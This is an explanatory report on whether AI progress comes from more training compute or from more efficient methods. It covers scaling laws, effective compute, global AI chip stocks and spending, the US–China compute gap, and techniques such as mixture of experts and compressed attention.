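# Bigger clusters or better methods: computing power and efficiency as sources of AI progress

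## What are the two tracks, and how is each measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and code by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models have improved along two tracks. Developers have trained them with more computing power, on ever larger clusters of specialised chips, and researchers have found better designs, training methods and data, which produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing. Most new models draw on both, so nobody can tell from the finished model how much each contributed. To separate them, researchers need a way to count computation, a measure of how good a model is, and a rule that relates one to the other.

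### How developers make a language model

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them. The first and usually longest stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence this one simple process produces.

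A freshly pretrained model can continue almost any text but is unreliable at following instructions or completing long tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training, addresses these weaknesses. The model attempts a problem, such as fixing a bug in a program. A grader scores the attempt, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and harmless assistant among the things that models learn at this stage. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model its knowledge and the later training lets it access that knowledge. For years pretraining took nearly all the effort. In *On DeepSeek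 and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates the change to 2024, when companies began to scale up RL that trains models to write out a chain of reasoning.

Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training did, but a popular model produces an enormous number of answers, and a reasoning model can use extra computation on one question by working at length before it replies. None of this counts as training compute, so it is easy to overlook when comparing models on that measure.

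The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, not to be confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A common rule of thumb for estimating pretraining compute is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses on each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens of text thus takes about 10^26 FLOP, the size of a large training run in 2026. That would take about 3,200 years on one chip sustaining a million billion operations per second, or about twelve days on 100,000 such chips if they never stalled.

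Better chips make each operation cheaper, so the same budget buys more FLOP, but they do not change how many FLOP a given training method needs. Amodei thinks of performance as a curve against dollars, and on that curve better chips have the same effect as a better training method. If the horizontal axis is FLOP instead, better chips count as growth in training compute rather than as part of the efficiency track.

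### Loss, the scaling law and benchmarks

The oldest measure of a language model is its loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, or token. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The error is 0.69 if the probability is 50%, 2.3 if it is 10%, 4.6 if it is 1%, and zero if it is 100%. The average over every token in a test text is the loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. A loss of 0.69 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words.

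The model must be tested on text it did not train on. OpenAI uses a held-out collection from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

Loss became central to the field because it falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results, the scaling law. In its basic form it reads:

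L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the loss that a model reaches with it. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is not fully predictable. For example, "music" or many other words could follow "I really like". A sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent α, a positive number well below 1, sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

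As a made-up example, suppose E is 1.7, α is 0.15, and the removable part of the loss is 0.4 at 10^24 FLOP, for a total loss of 2.1. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part, so the loss falls to 1.9 at 10^26 FLOP and 1.8 at 10^28. The second increase takes a hundred times as much compute as the first and lowers the loss by half as much.

The formula does not measure how useful a small drop in loss is, so what looks like a terrible bargain on paper may still be worthwhile in practice. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. He adds that another factor of ten may separate the skill of an undergraduate from that of a PhD. Amodei heads an AI laboratory and does not present these figures as measurements, but they explain why companies keep paying for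 the next factor of ten.

Loss has two weaknesses as a measure of overall progress. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out whatever the RL stage adds. It also stops being a fair comparison once the training data change, since a model whose training text resembles the test text will predict it better without being more capable. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, wanted to compare datasets from different years, so they replaced loss with ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results.

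Models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, and after that it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using models tested on several benchmarks to infer how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

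The index is useful for separating the two tracks because its calculation uses neither dates nor training compute, and so does not presuppose an answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, still finds that estimated capabilities rise in a straight line over time. However, the index shares the flaws of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively than others.

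### Efficiency gain and effective compute

The second track, better methods, is measured by efficiency gain, which is the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. If the old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs a quarter of that, the efficiency gain is 4. Equivalently, a developer who still uses the full 10^25 FLOP with the new method gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one.

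Amodei calls such a factor a "compute multiplier". He says every leading company finds many of them, mostly small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium-sized (about 2×), and occasionally very large (about 10×). If separate improvements don't interfere with each other, their gains multiply, so five improvements of 1.2× give a total of about 2.5×.

Researchers call the growth in efficiency over time "algorithmic progress." The term is a bit misleading, because the gains come from better training data as well as better architectures and training methods. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, data accounted for the larger share. For this reason, Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

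Effective compute puts the two tracks together. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. In the scaling law, an efficiency gain g simply turns C into g·C:

L = E + A·(g·C)^(−α)

If training compute grows 4.3× a year and efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows by 4.3 × 3, or about 13×, a year. Because the two factors multiply, we can split the credit by comparing their logarithms. The natural logarithms of 4.3 and 3 are 1.46 and 1.10, which add up to 2.56. On a logarithmic scale, more computing therefore supplies 1.46/2.56, or 57%, of the growth, and better methods supply the other 43%.

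That split depends on both growth rates, and the efficiency rate is the less certain one. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. With compute growth held at 4.3× a year, computing's share is 39% if efficiency improves 10× a year, 68% at 2×, and 27% at 50×.

A deeper problem is that the formula treats g as the same at every scale, so that a better method shifts the whole curve sideways. Ho points out that this is a simplification, because a new method may also change the curve's slope, and then the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses. If that happens often, the 57% and the 43% are not independent, and a lab that stopped buying chips could not count on still getting the 43% attributed to better methods.

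### Catching up and moving the frontier

In many disputes about efficiency, people confuse two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is a fall in the training compute needed to match a level of performance that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is reaching a level that no model has reached before. Better methods may help with both or with only one.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the teacher, is the clearest case. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. As catch-up progress, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho notes that if the largest models so far took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation lets developers match their capabilities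 with less compute, but doesn't let them reach a higher level with the same 10^25 FLOP.

Catch-up progress is also much easier to measure. Researchers pick a level of performance, list the models that reached it, and see how the compute requirement fell from year to year. Measuring the efficiency gain in a record-setting frontier model would require an equally strong model built with the old methods, and usually nobody has trained one. For instance, there is no public record of how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Researchers have to extrapolate the old methods' results to more compute than anyone has tested, or run their own experiments at a smaller scale.

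Investors confused the two tracks in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released models that in some respects came close to the best American ones at a lower training cost, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Amodei called that reaction baffling. He argued that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones seven to ten months older, at roughly the cost that the usual yearly decline would predict. He runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls on chips, so his estimate deserves some caution. But even without his estimate, a cheaper way to reach an old level of performance is poor evidence about how many chips the next level will take.

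### Who thinks what

The classic case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviews seventy years of AI research and finds that methods using more computation repeatedly beat methods built on human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but the system that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go two decades later, and statistical methods also won in speech recognition and computer vision.

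Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their supply of computation were fixed, even though its cost keeps falling exponentially. So they build their own knowledge into their systems. This helps for a while, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way of methods that would have made use of the cheaper computation.

Sutton's claim is about which methods last, though people often cite his essay as if it made methods irrelevant. He singles out search and learning, which are themselves methods, because they keep improving as computation grows. His evidence is four histories that he chose for their prominence. He does not count the general methods that received plenty of computation and still failed, so the evidence supports a strong tendency better than a law.

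Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks a lack of ideas now limits AI progress. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and the field was now back to research, "just with big computers". His main reasons were that the supply of text for pretraining is finite and that models still generalise far worse than people do. He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

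Within days, Sutskever clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but that something important will still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. This is much milder than the slogan. He also has a stake in this, since his company has less compute than the largest AI companies and is relying on research.

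Developments since then fit the clarification better than the slogan. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so pretraining is certainly still producing gains. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, however, which leaves it unclear whether larger runs or better methods produced the drop. Raschka remarked that he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP, which would help to tell the two tracks apart.

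In a conversation with Hannah Fry that Versolexis transcribed, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his laboratory puts about half of its effort into scaling and half into innovation. He bet that "you're going to need both" to reach artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human mind. When Harry Stebbings asked him in 2026 about the biggest bottleneck, he named compute, and not only for building bigger models, according to the Versolexis transcript. Amodei says that AI companies own many more chips than they need to train their headline models, and that they use the others largely for research and development, including the work that produces new methods.

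## How fast is computing power for AI growing?

The size of the largest training run, the world's stock of AI chips and the money companies spend are three different quantities, but people often quote a growth rate for one as if it applied to the others. A company can buy chips without training a bigger model on them, and because chips keep improving, the stock can grow much faster than spending. The size of the largest training run has grown fastest over the long run, but it also has the least reliable data of the three.

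### The largest training runs

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3× a year since 2010, the research site Our World in Data reported in December 2026. The data come from Epoch AI, which counts a model as notable if, for example, it improved on the state of the art or had over a million monthly users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The seven models with the highest estimates all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google.

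Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch's researchers prefer to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. Without those numbers, they start from the chips and the training time and assume how much of the chips' speed the developer achieved. If that information is also missing, they may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of other models. This last method makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and better methods, because it overestimates the compute of a model that did well thanks to better methods.

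The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident", a factor of 10 for "likely" estimates and a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones. A speculative estimate of 10^27 FLOP therefore has a 90% interval from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

The missing figures are probably a bigger problem than the wide intervals. About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, and many of these are the newest leading models. The estimated trend for recent years therefore depends heavily on which companies disclose information or build clusters that outsiders can measure.

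This makes it hard to say whether the largest runs are still growing at the old pace. Epoch AI earlier listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown roughly 5× a year since 2020. GPT-6 Astra came out fourteen months after Grok 4 and used less than twice as much compute. Growth of even 4.3× a year would have raised the record about 5.5-fold in that time. Epoch AI's narrowest error band is wider than the gap between the two models, and a lab that publishes nothing may have trained something larger, so what looks like a sharp slowdown may not be one.

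### The world's stock of chips

Chip sales are easier to track, because Nvidia and most of its competitors publish accounts. Epoch AI uses revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips of each type companies sold each quarter. It then converts these numbers into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the leading AI chip of 2023) that would have the same peak speed. Nvidia's newer B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

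The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7× to 4.1×), doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in service if chips take one quarter to go into service, and 12 million if they take two.

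Quarterly additions to the stock of computing power have grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. The longer trend of 3.3× a year is higher largely because it includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT came out. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the total stock will soon settle at about that rate too. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

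Other suppliers have meanwhile sped up. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total stock of AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025, which means companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total sold will pass 50 million by the end of the year.

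Computing capacity at individual sites has grown about as fast as the total. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months (about 3.3× a year) since xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months (about 2.3× a year), because newer chips do more work per watt.

### Who uses the chips

The leading labs use less of this stock than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of them at the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference:

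| Developer | H100-equivalents (best estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five total about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably in service at the time. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

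The growth estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years. In 2025 the company used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and half for inference.

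A single training run uses only a small share of the capacity of a fleet this size. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 1.7 million of them would take about sixteen days to match the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Labs rarely devote all their computing power to one model, so a growing fleet does not necessarily mean a proportionally larger training run.

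The labs have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total, which can't continue forever. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies with 20% of the world's AI compute grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, the labs could keep growing 4× a year only if the world more than doubled its spending on chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop abruptly at that point, since the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if spending stays flat.

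### Spending

Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on lasting assets such as chips and buildings, is the easiest of the three quantities to observe because listed companies report it every quarter. However, the figures also include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year and in May forecast similar growth for 2026. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 70% more money buys about 2.2 times as much computing power (1.7 × 1.3). That is a bit below the growth in chip sales, but the two are roughly consistent given how uncertain both inputs are. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending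 and a smaller part to better hardware.

At the end of October, Linford (2026) reported in *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers* that Amazon's capital spending had topped $77 billion in a single quarter, more than twice its cash flow. At that rate, Amazon alone would spend over $300 billion a year.

The AI labs mostly rent their chips, so their spending is recorded as an operating cost. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of this money goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which use it to pay for the data centres the labs rent. Adding the labs' bills to the cloud companies'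 capital spending therefore counts many of the chips twice.

### Why capacity for agents grew faster than raw compute

Arithmetic speed measures computing power reasonably well for training but poorly for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li of Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year in which raw compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6×. Agents are models that work through long tasks on their own, for example by editing files and running programs. They keep a long record of their earlier steps, which uses a lot of memory.

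Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, as a worked example. When the model reads a prompt, the chips process all the tokens in parallel, and their arithmetic speed is the limit. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must fetch the parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory again. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so each fetch takes about 0.9 milliseconds, during which much of the arithmetic hardware is idle.

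Operators serve hundreds of users at once, so that one fetch of the parameters works for all of them. But each user also needs a separate store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which the chips also have to read for every token. The cache takes up about 0.3 gigabytes for a text of 8,500 tokens and about 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second in response to prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in response to prompts of 128,000.

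Faster arithmetic does little to speed up the writing stage, while faster memory and faster links between chips help directly. Li's index includes memory and communication as well as arithmetic, so it reflects improvements in new chips that a count of FLOP leaves out. The size of the gap depends on the model used to estimate it. In May, Epoch AI estimated that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year and compute 3.4×, but that inference capacity was growing about 3.4× a year for both short and long prompts.

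Demand seems to be growing faster than either estimate of supply. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold in a year, though some of those tokens come from small, cheap models. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, even as the price users pay for a given level of performance kept falling. More inference capacity also helps with training, because in RL the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts.

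### The United States and China

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production, so the shares may not count smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

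The shares also describe where the chips are, not who uses them, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts this foreign capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. For comparison, 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 is about 2 million, so renting adds a good deal to what China has at home.

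The gap is wider for the largest single sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times as many. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the Horinger figure from satellite images. They identified the cooling equipment at each building and calculated how much heat it could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can draw. Coloured blurs on the cooling fans showed that they were turning. They then used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay, to estimate which chips were in the buildings.

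These inferences leave a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger is also expensive for its size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic are $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or about $50,000 each. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

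### What could slow the expansion

Electricity is the most discussed constraint. The world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So far power has not stopped the growth of the largest sites, which go from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power capacity would grow about 2.5× a year, somewhat slower than the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025.

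Electricity alone has not let China match the United States in AI computing, because China lacks advanced chips. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast build-out of power generation that could help it narrow the gap. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 GW, against 56 GW in the United States. So China has over 40% as much data-centre power as the United States but, going by the customs data, only about 14% as much AI computing.

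High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor, limits chip production even outside China. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, consider it so decisive that they forecast chip production through 2027 from projected memory shipments. US export controls make this bottleneck worse for Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. More memory would only partly help, because Huawei's chips also get less computing out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

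The evidence on financing is mixed. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to rely more on borrowing or savings. In August its researcher Campbell Hutcheson studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investors have since become more nervous. The Nasdaq share index fell 2.9% after Amazon reported its spending, and Nvidia was discussing whether to guarantee a customer's loans, as Linford reported.

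Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute, against revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news digest *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Revenue was still growing 47% from one quarter to the next, so the burden is lighter than that comparison suggests, but it would become very heavy if growth stopped. Some of the planned capacity is also uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that include a right to terminate.

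Local opposition is the newest of these constraints and the hardest to quantify. Just before the US elections of November 2026, nine candidates for governor wanted to pause construction of new data centres (Linford, 2026, *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 13 states would host 70% of the US capacity planned for 2028, and ten of those states were electing governors. A few state governments could therefore delay a large part of the expansion. Growth figures for 2026 would not yet show any effect, because this capacity is planned for 2028.

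### How older forecasts have held up

In 2025, Epoch AI studied over 500 AI supercomputers and found that the computing performance of the leading ones had grown 2.5× a year since 2019, while their power needs and hardware costs had doubled every year. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. At 2.5× a year, that would grow to about 1 million by November 2026, and Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million. If the trend continues to the start of 2030, the largest site will have about 18 million, nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

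The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has also grown in line with an earlier projection, quadrupling between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The forecasts about training runs are much harder to check. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast covers only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. Many of the newest leading models are missing from the data, so a low count in January 2027 could mean either that labs had trained fewer large models than expected or that they had published less about them.

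## Which techniques save computation, and how?

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a stack of dozens of similar layers with two parts each. The attention part lets a token draw on earlier tokens, so its cost grows with the length of the text. The feed-forward part then processes each token on its own, and it holds most of the parameters. Some techniques make one of these parts cheaper. Others change the number format, the training procedure or the text. Most of them save on one cost and add to another:

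| Technique | What it mainly cuts | What it costs in return |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token, in training and inference | Memory for all the experts, more traffic between chips |
| Compressed or sparse attention | Memory and operations on long texts, mostly at inference | Some detail about earlier text |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Memory, traffic between chips and time per operation | Slightly higher loss |
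| Muon and similar optimisers | Training tokens needed to reach a given loss | Extra work at each update |
| Data selection and synthesis | Training tokens needed to reach a given performance | Computing to filter or generate the text |

DeepSeek's open-weight V4 models combine all five. Their technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), gives enough detail to work through the numbers.

### Mixture of experts

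In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer combines their outputs. The router and the experts are trained together, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts.

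The larger of the two models, V4-Pro, has 61 layers, each with 384 experts to choose from and one more that processes every token. For each token, a layer uses six of the 384. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but only 49 billion of them, about 3%, are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

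That is about a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The true figure is somewhat higher because the rule leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with each other.

A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP for the same text, 33 times as much as the sparse model. This ratio overstates the savings from sparsity, because a dense model that applied all its parameters to every token would almost certainly perform better. A fair comparison would use a dense model that performs as well as the sparse one, and that model would have far fewer than 1.6 trillion parameters.

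Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, compared sparse and dense models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained over 300 models to work out which designs gain most, then tested their prediction by training a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters (0.85 billion of them active) and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The sparse model averaged 45.5 on a broad set of benchmarks and the dense one 44.0, although the dense model was far ahead on one set of hard reasoning tasks (48.0 against 35.7).

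The sparse model used less than a seventh of the computation. Comparing it with a dense model of the same total size would have put the saving at a factor of 21, almost three times the real gain.

These runs were small; the sparse model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1,900 times less than V4-Pro. In the experiments behind the prediction, the advantage of mixtures grew with training compute, and the sparsest designs always had the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. An earlier study found that the advantage disappears above a certain size. Tian and colleagues think that study put sparse models at a disadvantage by training every model on the same amount of text, since sparse models do best with fewer active parameters and more text.

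Other work mostly supports these findings. The 446 controlled experiments in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also suggest that the best share of parameters to activate shrinks as models grow. A research overview in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) mentions tests beyond 50 billion parameters in which sparse models matched or beat dense ones at similar or lower cost. The saving therefore probably holds at large scale, but the factor of seven is a small-scale result.

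The technique saves operations but not memory, because the chips must hold all 1.6 trillion parameters, since any of them may be used for the next token. The experts also sit on different chips, so every layer has to send each token's data to the right experts and collect the results, which takes time. DeepSeek hides most of this delay by dividing the experts into small groups, or waves, and moving data for the next wave while the current one computes. The same data still travels between the chips, but they spend less time waiting for it. Inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with a strong conventional version, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most.

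### Compressed and sparse attention

In ordinary attention, the KV cache holds two lists of numbers for every token in each layer, a key and a value. For each new token, the layer compares a query with all the earlier keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. After a million tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons in every layer, so the work of reading a text grows with the square of its length.

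V4-Pro alternates between two kinds of attention layer that need less computation. The first kind merges every four tokens into a single entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small scoring network ranks these entries using very low-precision numbers, and full attention uses only the 1,024 highest-ranked. The second kind merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough for attention to use them all. Both kinds also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most.

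DeepSeek reports that the cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size that a common attention design would need. A rough calculation shows why. In each layer, the common design stores eight keys and eight values per token, each with 128 two-byte numbers, for a total of 4,096 bytes. A V4-Pro entry is a single list of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value. Most of the numbers take only one byte, so the entry needs 576 bytes. Averaged over all the layers, V4-Pro stores one entry for about every eight tokens, or roughly 72 bytes per token in each layer. Over 61 layers and a million tokens, the cache shrinks from about 250 gigabytes to about 5. Kimi K2.6 needs almost 5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens.

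The advantage over DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, is smaller, because V3.2 was already efficient. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic that V3.2 needs for each new token and 10% of the cache, even though it has more active parameters (49 billion against 37 billion). The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache. On short texts these savings mostly disappear, because attention is then a small part of the computation.

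The savings follow directly from the design, but it is less certain that compression preserves quality. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5 before any later training. So compression does not prevent good results on long texts. But the models also differ in size, data and optimiser, and V4 might have scored even higher with ordinary attention. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with full attention for its first trillion tokens, and V4-Pro for longer, before introducing sparse attention.

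Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a different approach in Kimi K3. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of the model's 93 layers store a fixed-size summary that is updated as the model processes the text, and only the other 24 can access the whole text. Memory use therefore grows with the length of the text in only about a quarter of the layers.

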